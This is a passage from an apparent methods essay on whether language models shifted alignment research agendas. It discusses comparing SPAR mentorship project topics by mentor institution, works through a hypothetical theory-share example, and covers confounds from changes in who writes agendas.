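The project lists contain enough detail for a comparison by institution. SPAR, a research mentorship program, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, with each mentor's affiliation and several topic tags. Researchers could calculate each topic's share of the projects led by mentors at universities, companies and nonprofits, then compare those shares with agendas from the same type of institution. They would first have to remove projects outside alignment, such as one on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

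Suppose theory makes up 10% of the average company agenda and 12% of projects with company mentors, but 50% of the average nonprofit agenda and 20% of projects with nonprofit mentors. The company figures roughly agree. The nonprofit gap could mean that nonprofits promote theory more than they practice it, or that theoretical work is hard to divide into short projects. Asking a few mentors would help distinguish between these explanations.

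Fellowships have incentives too. Programs choose mentors who can attract applicants and projects that can produce a result on schedule, and they may depend on the same funders as agenda writers. Some people also contribute to both fellowships and agendas. One SPAR project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, builds on Anthropic's research into misaligned agents, and Song also helped plan the *Singapore Consensus*. Agreement between that agenda and this project would be only weak evidence that two groups had reached the same view independently.

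### When the new authors are part of the shift

A serious objection to all these corrections is that language models may have changed which problems the field works on partly by changing who works on them. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to do alignment research. If companies then published more agendas, the new mix of authors was a result of language models, and holding that mix constant would remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

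The part of the change within groups is the better measure of whether language models changed researchers' minds. The uncorrected average is the better measure of whether language models changed the problems that a newcomer or funder is likely to read about, because it includes new authors as well as changes of view. In the first example, the 20-point fall in theory is a real change in the published advice, even though no institution changed its own advice.

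Neither figure shows that language models were the cause. Companies might have expanded their safety research anyway because of new regulation, and philanthropic funding can grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. Researchers should check whether companies' share of agendas was already rising before language models arrived.
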